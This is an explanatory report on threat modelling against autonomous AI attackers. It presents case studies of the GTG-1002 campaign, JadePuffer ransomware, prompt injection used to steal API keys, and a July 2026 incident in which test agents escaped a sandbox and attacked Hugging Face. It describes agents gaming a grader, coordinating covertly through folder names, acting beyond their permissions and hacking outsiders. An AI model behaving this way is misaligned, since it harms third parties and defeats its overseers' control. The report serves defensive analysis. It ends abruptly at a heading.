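# Threat models when the attacker is an autonomous AI agent

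## Threat models and the attacker they assume

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what those attackers can and cannot do. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because no defence stops every attacker and all of them take money or effort. Most threat models in daily use assume, usually without saying so, that the attacker is a person or a group of people. Software has now begun to do the attacker's work. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's own AI product carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. How well an older threat model works against such an attacker depends on how much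 it relies on the attacker being human.

Designers of Internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages, have long taken their advice on threat models from Rescorla and Korver's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2003). It says that a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly put others out of scope. Rescorla's *SSL and TLS* (2001) had already explained why designers need to rule some threats out. An unbreakable safe protects papers from a thief who tries to open it, but not from a camera hidden in the office, and a designer who tries to counter every such possibility never finishes. The designer therefore estimates what the attacker can do and pays for protection only up to the point where it costs more than the risk. Rescorla also noted that if an attack designers thought impractical turns out to be simple, they face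 a window of vulnerability until they revise both the model and the systems they built on it.

### The parts of a threat model

*CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, uses a college library's website as its worked example. The analyst first lists the assets an attacker might want, such as login details, personal data, the ability to run code on the server and the site's availability. The analyst then lists the entry points where an outsider can interact with the system, such as the login page. The guide also defines nine trust levels, from an anonymous visitor to the database account that can read and write everything, and marks which levels may access each asset and entry point. An anonymous visitor can open the login page, a student with a valid password can search for books, and only the website administrator can see the audit records. The analyst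 then uses this information to list possible threats, rank them and decide what to do about each. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* adds that one pass never finds everything and that the analysis must be repeated as the application changes.

A threat model also describes the attacker's goals (money, secrets, disruption), access (a stranger on the Internet, or an employee with a password), capabilities, and resources (people, time, money and computing). In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a Sandia National Laboratories report for the US government's security assessments, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) complained that analysts often reduced this description to labels such as "hacktivist" or "nation state", which carry preconceptions about motive and means. They preferred a matrix that scores eight levels of attacker on attributes of commitment and resources.

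One of the matrix's measures is the number of technical personnel, which makes sense when each extra line of work needs another person. It is much less clear what number to enter for an attacker that can start another copy of a program. The report's informal definition of a threat has the same problem, since it begins with "a person or organization".

### The attacker in cryptography

Cryptographers describe an attacker by what it could do, with little regard for what it is likely to do. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) called their attacker the saboteur. It can obtain any message that passes through the network, alter or replay messages, start a conversation with any user, and be the recipient in one. The only firm barrier is the encryption, which Dolev and Yao assumed to be unbreakable.

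Dolev and Yao give an example in which such an attacker reads a secret message without breaking the encryption. Write $E_B(M)$ for a message $M$ encrypted so that only B can read it. A sends $E_B(M)$ to B with A's name attached unencrypted, and B confirms receipt by encrypting $M$ for the named sender and sending it back. The attacker, Z, intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with Z's and passes it on. B follows the protocol and replies with $E_Z(M)$, which Z can read. Dolev and Yao proved that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes the problem. Wrapping $M$ in a further layer of encryption as well looks safer, but it lets Z read $M$ again.

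They defined a protocol as insecure if any sequence of the saboteur's permitted moves, however long, yields $M$ unencrypted. They also assumed that chance favors the saboteur, so if an attack needs A to start a conversation at a particular moment, A does.

Other cryptographic models drop the assumption of perfect encryption and limit the adversary's computing power instead. They measure an adversary by its advantage:

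$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{the adversary breaks the system}] - \Pr[\text{guessing breaks the system}]$$

A system counts as secure if every adversary limited to a feasible amount of computation has only a negligible advantage. The designer ensures this by making the key long enough, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Neither kind of model includes the adversary's wages, sleep or patience, so the same proof applies whether the adversary is a student, an intelligence service or an AI agent.

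These proofs cover the messages but not the machines at either end. Rescorla and Korver give the Internet's attacker nearly complete control of the channel, much as Dolev and Yao did, but assume that the computers at the ends have not been compromised, because protecting against a compromised one is "extraordinarily difficult". Arkko and Farrell (2020) revisited that assumption in *RFC 3552 additions*, which proposed changes to the guidelines. Intruders do much of their work at those ends, in laptops, mail accounts and servers. Defenders there seldom have a proof, so they rely on what they know about intruders.

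### An intrusion, stage by stage

In an invented case, a man wants to steal and sell the customer records of a furniture wholesaler with sixty employees. He starts with reconnaissance. Over a few evenings, he reads the company's website and its employees' public profiles, and works out who does the bookkeeping.

Next he needs a way in. He might look for a vulnerability, a flaw in the company's software, and an exploit, a working way to use it. A flaw the software's maker does not yet know about is a zero-day, and those are hard to get. He needs none of this, because the bookkeeper reused her mail password on another site, which leaked it. A password is one kind of credential, which is anything that proves an identity to a system. Her mail account is now his foothold, the first place inside the company from which he can act.

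The bookkeeper's account cannot open the customer database, so the attacker looks for one that can. Moving from one compromised account or machine to another is called lateral movement. It takes him ten days because he has a day job and is also attacking two other companies. He skips an old test server because it looks dull. Along the way he sets up a second route in, so that a changed password will not shut him out. This is called persistent access. Finally he copies the records and leaves. The company notices five weeks after he first signed in, a period called the dwell time.

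Serious operations follow the same outline but take longer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that preparing to attack a well-defended target takes months, and that keeping the foothold can take months more. Defenders use MITRE ATT&CK, a shared database of attackers' tactics and techniques, to record what intruders do at each stage.

### What everyday practice takes for granted

The furniture company had several chances to catch its intruder, most of them because he was one man with a limited number of evenings to work in. Security practice depends on such limits far more than a reader of its documents would realise. In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular, a firm that tests how well AI models can carry out attacks, calls the central limit "attacker scarcity", meaning that sophisticated attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, so only a few targets ever face them. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues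 (2026) argue more broadly in *Signals in the Noise* that the frameworks analysts use to describe attackers assume human motives, timescales and limits of thought and organisation.

*A Manifesto for Post-AI Security* extends the charge to ATT&CK and to STRIDE, a checklist that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. That seems too strong, at least for STRIDE. Its six categories don't refer to a person's limits, and tampering, for example, belongs in the same category whether a person or an AI agent does it. Analysts assume a human attacker later, when they decide how likely each threat is and how much defence is enough. Those decisions rest mainly on seven assumptions, each of which supports some common practice.

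1. A human directs each step. When responders find an infected machine they cut its contact with the outside, expecting the attack to stall without its operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues foresee malicious software that carries on inside a victim's network with little or no such contact.

2. The attack goes in sequence. Monitoring teams sort alerts by stage and count on breaking the chain at one link. Bollinger and colleagues adopt the Diamond Model, a standard scheme that describes an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, but warn that its assumption of sequential campaigns may fit AI badly.

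3. Attention is scarce. Teams rank flaws one at a time and repair them from the top, so the minor ones can stay open for months. This is tolerable as long as nobody has the patience to try them in combination.

4. Coordination is costly. An attacker with a small staff can hit many targets in the same way, or a few targets each in its own way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that conventional worms and botnets (self-spreading programs and networks of hijacked machines) run the same playbook everywhere, so one patch or one shared signature can stop them all. Organisations that circulate signatures of known attacks are relying on that sameness.

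5. People rest. Many organisations look at most alerts in office hours. The practice does not require attackers to keep office hours too, and plenty of them don't. It requires them to be slow enough that an intrusion which began on Saturday is still in its early stages on Monday. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, from a company that sells monitoring software, puts the human limit at a handful of simultaneous sessions, with breaks for food and sleep.

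6. Skill is rare. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, set out a method in which an organisation matches its defences to the level of adversary it expects. A small company can then reasonably prepare for clumsy attackers only. Irregular gives the example of a software firm with fifty employees, which escapes expert attention because the experts have better targets, however weak its defences.

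7. Attackers fear punishment. Employers give staff and contractors wide access and keep logs, trusting that people who know the logs lead back to them will behave. Police and governments name and charge foreign hackers partly in the same hope.

The first six assumptions overlap a good deal. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* assumes an adversary who is technically sophisticated, wants the largest total profit from many different victims, and is "constrained primarily by human labor". If labour is the main constraint, cheap substitutes for it weaken several of these assumptions at once, and a defender who counted each as a separate safeguard has fewer safeguards than it seemed. Fear of punishment is separate because it concerns what an attacker is willing to do.

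Some evidence already suggests that the sixth is a poor guide. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of real attacks that used AI according to the ATT&CK database. Their findings challenge the habit of judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or by the number of techniques used. All three work at Anthropic and studied only attackers the company had investigated, so others may differ.

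### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can choose and carry out actions toward a goal. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces more. Because the model can only produce text, a developer connects it to software that can act, such as a web browser, an email program or a command line. The model receives the goal and a record of everything so far, and writes out the next action. The software performs that action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A person may approve every action, or none. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow might read the error logs, guess at the cause, change a setting, measure the speed and try again. Many agents also keep notes that outlast a single session,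 and *A Manifesto for Post-AI Security* includes such memory in its definition of an agent.

The loop distinguishes an agent from older attack software. A worm that meets an unfamiliar system does whatever its author wrote for that case, or fails. An agent can read the error message and try something else, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues doubt that one patch or signature would stop a thousand agents the way it stops a thousand copies of a worm. This report uses words such as "goal" and "choose" for convenience. Bollinger and colleagues do too, and caution that these words imply nothing about whether a machine has intentions as a person does.

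An attacker may run an agent from outside the target or gain influence over one that the victim has installed. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* focuses on the second case because such an agent is capable and already inside the target.

Agents have limits of their own. Every turn of the loop takes computing time, and an early mistake can cause later steps to fail. An agent also needs a model, and using the strongest ones usually requires a connection to one of a few cloud providers. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for an agent out of control. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines, does not need that connection.

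## What makes an attacker autonomous

An autonomous attacker is an AI agent, or a group of agents, that makes the tactical decisions in an attack without a human choosing each step. These decisions include which machine to look at next, which flaw to try and what to do when a password fails. A human may still have set the goal by picking the victim and deciding what to get out of them. Using an AI agent doesn't determine how autonomous an attack is, because a person may still be approving the agent's actions.

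The answers give four cases.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who makes the tactical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | A human | A human, with AI doing pieces of the work |
| AI as operator | A human | An AI agent |
| Scripted malware | A human | Nobody during the attack, because the author fixed them beforehand |
| Unintended attack | No human wanted this attack | An AI agent |

The man who stole the furniture wholesaler's records could have used any of the first three. He could have asked a chatbot to write a convincing email to the bookkeeper and done the rest himself. He could have given an agent the company's name, asked for the customer records and left it to work unsupervised. Or he could have released a program that tries the same leaked passwords at every small firm it finds. The unintended attack needs no thief. It could happen if the wholesaler's own office agent had to write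 a sales report, found that its account couldn't open the customer database, and broke in to get the figures.

In the year to March 2026, most of the attackers Guru and colleagues studied still used AI mainly as a tool. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, 560 used its AI model, Claude, to help develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, where each step depends on what the previous one found.

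### Attacks that no human intended

AI agents have attacked systems without a human attacker directing them. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that hacked the systems they worked in while doing routine office tasks, although nobody had asked them to or tried to trick them into it. Agents have also attacked outsiders. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability in July 2026, and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, with no human attacker involved.

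People disagree about whether such attacks are unintended. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American. Critics such as Mitchell argue that talk of AI "going rogue" draws attention away from the people who built agents to find exploits and then put them in environments with few restrictions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised.

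Both are right about the hacking tests. Humans asked the agents to hack but didn't choose those victims. Since an attack's goal includes its victim, the tests still count as unintended attacks, though the humans are more to blame than the word "unintended" suggests. Mitchell's objection is much weaker against Irregular's results, because those agents were doing ordinary office work. But Irregular's agents were in a laboratory, and a company's real office may give agents fewer openings or more supervision.

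### Attacks by agents and attacks on agents

People often discuss autonomous attackers together with prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which someone hides instructions in text that another person's agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell them apart. An agent that sorts a company's mail may therefore forward the last month's invoices to a stranger because an email instructed it to. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a research survey, treats the security of agents and the use of agents for hacking as separate subjects.

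The distinction between attacks by an agent and attacks on an agent matters for a threat model because an attacker's agent has to find a way in, while the victim's agent is already inside, with an account and permissions. In an attack on an agent, the attacker may be a person with a text editor and no AI.

In a single operation, an attack on one AI agent can supply the computing for attacks by others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, labelled GTG-50020, who planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including keys that gave paid access to several companies' AI models. The criminal's own attack software then switched to the stolen keys and continued attacking the same vendor and others, at the vendor's expense. A follow-on campaign hit about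 thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal also tried to get access to an unreleased version of Claude but never succeeded.

Successful prompt injection also lets an outside attacker set the goal for the victim's agent. The agent still makes the tactical decisions, with its usual permissions, so in terms of the four cases, the attacker has gained an AI operator without having to run one.

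### The trouble with a single scale

Other writers measure autonomy in levels. The roboticist Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the levels used for self-driving cars. At Level 2, the AI suggests a plan and a human carries it out. At Level 3, the system can run a whole attack in a well-defined setting but needs a human for unusual cases. At Level 5, it needs no human under any conditions. He argued that no Level 5 system existed in mid-2025. He also argued that companies were selling automation, which carries out predefined tasks, as autonomy, which requires adapting to situations the designers never programmed.

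Under his strict test, a system isn't fully autonomous if a human can veto its work at any point. He applied the test to XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its makers called it fully autonomous, but their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. The test is sensible for a company deciding whether it can leave a product unsupervised, but less useful to someone defending a network. If an attacker spends five minutes approving a day of an agent's work, the agent fails the test, but the victim faces almost the same attack as it would without that approval step.

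The same level number also means different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 research systems built for attack at Level 3, the top of its scale, and these systems mostly run without human approval. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, Level 3 means that a human has to be ready to step in. Many of the surveyed systems also worked inside sealed test environments, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would perform against a defended company.

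*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) separates five properties that affect how much harm an agent can do, instead of using a single scale: how long a task runs, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its surroundings are, how much authority it has, and whether it can create further agents. The questions about goals and tactics have the narrower purpose of showing where a human's limits still constrain an attack.

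### A worm from 1988

If autonomy meant only running without a human, the Morris worm of 1988 would have been more autonomous than most of the AI-driven attacks of 2025 and 2026. The worm was a program that began copying itself between computers on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had infected several thousand, about a tenth of the machines then on the Internet. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, did not steer it after releasing it.

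Morris had set the worm's goal and written in several ways for it to get into a machine. If one failed, the worm tried another, which looks a little like making tactical decisions, but nobody was making such decisions once the worm was released. Morris had misjudged how often it should reinfect a machine that already had a copy, so the copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt. No copy could notice the problem and reinfect less often.

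*LLM agents security duality* likewise separates agents from older attack software by whether they revise their actions as results come in. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a programmer can write many branches into conventional software and a weak agent may keep repeating a failed step. In practice, the difference is clearest when the attack meets an obstacle that its author didn't foresee.

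### GTG-1002, the campaign with human checkpoints

The state-linked campaign of September 2025 is harder to classify because people and software shared the tactical decisions. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which labels the group behind the campaign GTG-1002.

The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the framework broke the attack into small technical jobs, handed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at a handful of the roughly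 thirty targets.

People still made the largest decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Extracting the contents of a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of the operator's.

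Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work is a measure of labour. It is a poor guide to control, because an operator who refuses approval stops the attack on that victim, however little time he has spent on it. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest and most human part. He thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without the AI, and described it as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

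The operators had reason to keep checking Claude's work because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is not very reassuring, since an operator with a more dependable model has less reason to keep the checkpoints.

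Outside experts complained that they could verify little of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. A security specialist who writes as djnn made a similar complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often humans had stepped in and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

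Beaumont is right that the techniques were old, and Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but this has no bearing on who made the decisions. Easterly's questions do bear on that, and only Anthropic has the logs needed to answer them. The company relied heavily on speed as evidence of autonomy. Its summary at first gave a rate of thousands of requests per second, which it corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script can go faster, so speed cannot show that an agent was adapting. The detailed record of what Claude did with each result is better evidence, but outsiders haven't seen it.

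If Anthropic's account is broadly right, GTG-1002 used AI as an operator, while a human set the goal and kept a few of the biggest tactical decisions. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the system "semi-autonomous" and says the humans moved from operators to supervisors. Standard ways of recording attacks would miss this shift. Guru and colleagues counted 30 ATT&CK techniques in the campaign, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used, and ATT&CK had no entry for an agent choosing its next technique by itself.

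### JadePuffer and the human behind it

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, July 2026) describes what Clark's company, the cloud security firm Sysdig, considers the first documented ransomware attack run from end to end by an AI agent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Sysdig, which named the attacker JadePuffer, captured the intruder's code, so this case doesn't depend on an AI developer's account of its own product.

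The intruder entered through a known flaw in an Internet-facing server that ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for credentials, set up persistent access and then attacked the real target, a separate production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, removed the originals, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

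Clark inferred that the attacker was an AI agent from four pieces of evidence. One was that the code was full of plain-language comments explaining why each step came next and which databases were worth the most. Human attackers rarely annotate code they will use once, but language models routinely do. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked a chatbot for each piece and pasted it in.

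The timing makes that unlikely. At one point the intruder created an administrator account and failed to log in with it. Thirty-one seconds later it submitted a 15-line correction that fixed the cause, and the next login worked. A prepared script could have retried as quickly, but its author would have had to foresee that failure. Clark found the same pattern several times during the attack, and each correction addressed the error before it.

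Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the intruder acted on ordinary written text planted on the target in ways that made sense only if something had read and understood it. A simple scanner would have ignored the text, but a person could have read it, so this evidence is strongest in combination with the timing. The behavior also suggests that an attacker's agent is vulnerable to something like prompt injection.

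The last item is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, which would have appeared many times in a language model's training data. It is also a working wallet address that has received about 46 bitcoin. The agent may have reproduced the example from its training data, or the operator may control the wallet. Clark can't tell which, so the address adds little to the case for an agent.

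Five days later, the security company Expel responded with *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026). In it, Expel analyst Aaron Walton objected that reports had overlooked the operator. He argued that a human still directed the model, and seemingly an unskilled one, who had neither made sure the decryption keys were kept nor supplied a Bitcoin address. The claim about the address doesn't quite match Clark's findings, since the note did contain one, though perhaps not one that belonged to the operator. Walton was more concerned that blaming the AI would draw attention away from the person responsible.

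In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark conceded that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The administrator's login for the database also came from outside the attack that Sysdig observed, probably from an earlier break-in. Clark still maintained that the model's decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end".

Much of this dispute goes away once the two questions are separated, because Walton is talking about who set the goal and Clark mostly about who made the tactical decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) says the agent worked without human supervision "at the tactical level". This is more careful than "end-to-end" because it allows for the human who picked the victim and the login that somebody had obtained beforehand.

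### The lost key

JadePuffer's oddest mistake was in handling the encryption key, which is what a ransomware victim pays for. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once, and didn't store it or send it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the encrypted records even by paying.

A second attack makes it less likely that the operator wanted destruction and added the ransom note as cover. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the same contact address turned up in a new, purpose-built ransomware program aimed at stored AI models. The program locks its encryption keys so that whoever holds a matching private key can release the data, so somebody evidently wanted recovery to be possible. Clark takes the upgrade as a sign that the operator was investing in better tools between attacks.

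More probably, the first attack lost the key through a mistake that nobody caught. An experienced criminal who reviewed each step would have caught it, because without the key the attack earns nothing from a victim who asks for proof. The mistake fits Clark's account of an agent left to make its own tactical decisions, but it also fits Walton's account of an amateur, who might have watched every step and still missed the problem. The lost key by itself therefore doesn't prove that no human was watching. For the victim, an unsupervised agent was in one respect worse than a competent gang, which could have given the data back.

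### Which assumptions each kind of autonomy weakens

Security practice relies on several assumptions about human attackers, and they don't all fail at the same degree of autonomy. The assumption that skill is rare begins to weaken as soon as AI is a useful tool, because people who can't write malicious software can have AI write it for them. An AI operator weakens it further. JadePuffer's victim lost a production database, and if Walton is right, the person behind the attack was a beginner.

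Long before AI agents existed, scripted worms disproved the assumption that a human directs each step of an attack. But a worm's copies were all alike, which helped defenders, and they lose that advantage when an agent makes the tactical decisions. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that agents will make customised attacks cheaper by adapting to what they find on each compromised system. The assumptions that attention is scarce, coordination is costly and attacks proceed in sequence also depend on who makes the tactical decisions. For example, GTG-1002's framework investigated several targets at once, and JadePuffer tested two explanations for its failed login at the same time.

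Whether an attack pauses depends on the checkpoints where a human must approve the next step. Although Claude could work at any hour, GTG-1002 mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop. Human approval may well explain this, since an agent that reaches a checkpoint on Friday evening has to wait for its operator to return. Attackers can also arrange the work so that less of it has to wait, as with another group, operating from China, whose agents Anthropic says kept searching for new software flaws while their owners were away. How often an agent needs a human, and for what, is therefore a much better guide to how much time a weekend gives an intruder than the share of the work the AI does.

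Whether fear of punishment can deter an attack depends on who sets the goal. It still mostly applies in cases like GTG-1002 and JadePuffer, because a person chose the victims and the police can in principle charge that person. It fails when the attack is unintended, because nobody is weighing the risk of arrest. The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution can then only influence the people who decide beforehand what an agent may do and how closely to watch it.

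## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents running those models reached the Internet from inside the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they were trying to cheat on the test. Nobody intended the attack, but it is the best-documented one by AI agents so far. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a reconstruction, and three outside researchers read the agents' records, whereas only Anthropic had the detailed logs for GTG-1002.

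### The test

OpenAI described the test, ExploitGym, in a 26 August technical report on the incident. Each agent receives software with a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit for it. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a flag, a piece of data that it should only be able to reach by breaking in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

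Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The agents' persistence was a problem on this test because many of its tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

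OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without Internet access. But the agents could reach a shared server that supplied them with software packages, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server's software.

### Warnings before the attack

The agents had begun to misuse the shared server in the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the Internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the Internet access.

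A clearer warning came on 27 June, the day after the agents gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool detected something scanning machines inside the research network, and responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

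On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and told the software's maker about it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though on-call staff had come across it eight days earlier. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand if the staff saw a test program misbehaving, since they would surely have treated the same activity from a stranger as an intrusion. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

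### How the agents shared findings

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the agents soon found another way to post. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could create folders on the server and that other agents could read the folders' names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

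These counts come from Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Working together, the agents first found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, which Greenblatt (2026) says took them less than four hours. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent the following days looking for ways to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

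About ten hours after the board began, a new agent joined with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The newcomer then began assigning work to other agents, which passed parts of it on. While active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

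The agents also developed rules for working together. They set up mailboxes for private replies and split large files across thousands of folder names. An agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some of them began signing important messages cryptographically.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to produce information for the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and ask them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. An agent working alone couldn't have learned from such an experiment, because its run would have been over. This is the advantage of an agent collective, a large number of agents that share findings and build on one another's progress.

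The collective was often badly organised, though. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. A few read the board and refused to take part, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent had reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission.

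### Inside Hugging Face

On 9 July the agents took over an application that somebody else was running on a cloud service, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next morning an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. For the rest of that day, agents mostly tried to get into private datasets. Some agents requested access, and a few of those requests succeeded.

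The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 UTC, the agent that had found the credentials obtained internal data from one of the production servers that run Hugging Face's live service. Another agent repeated the method and posted it. A third set up a place on the board to organise the work. Over the day, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

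At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 700 agents that joined the attack.

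The agents took little of what they could reach. They held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts, but the company found that they had opened only five customer datasets and some technical records of search queries. The five datasets all appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

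At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on and downloaded the four repositories early on 13 July. Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day. The attack had lost most of its strength by then, so the lockout is weak evidence of how well the same response would have worked against the full group.

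### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion, without help from OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous agent framework" whose operator and model were unknown. It had also reported the attack to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

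Meanwhile, agents in OpenAI's tests had turned back to the company's own network. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there, and within six hours OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. By then, more than eleven days had passed since agents regained access to the Internet, and six days since Hugging Face had locked them out. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself.

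The two companies linked their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's shared server. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

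### Why the accounts differ

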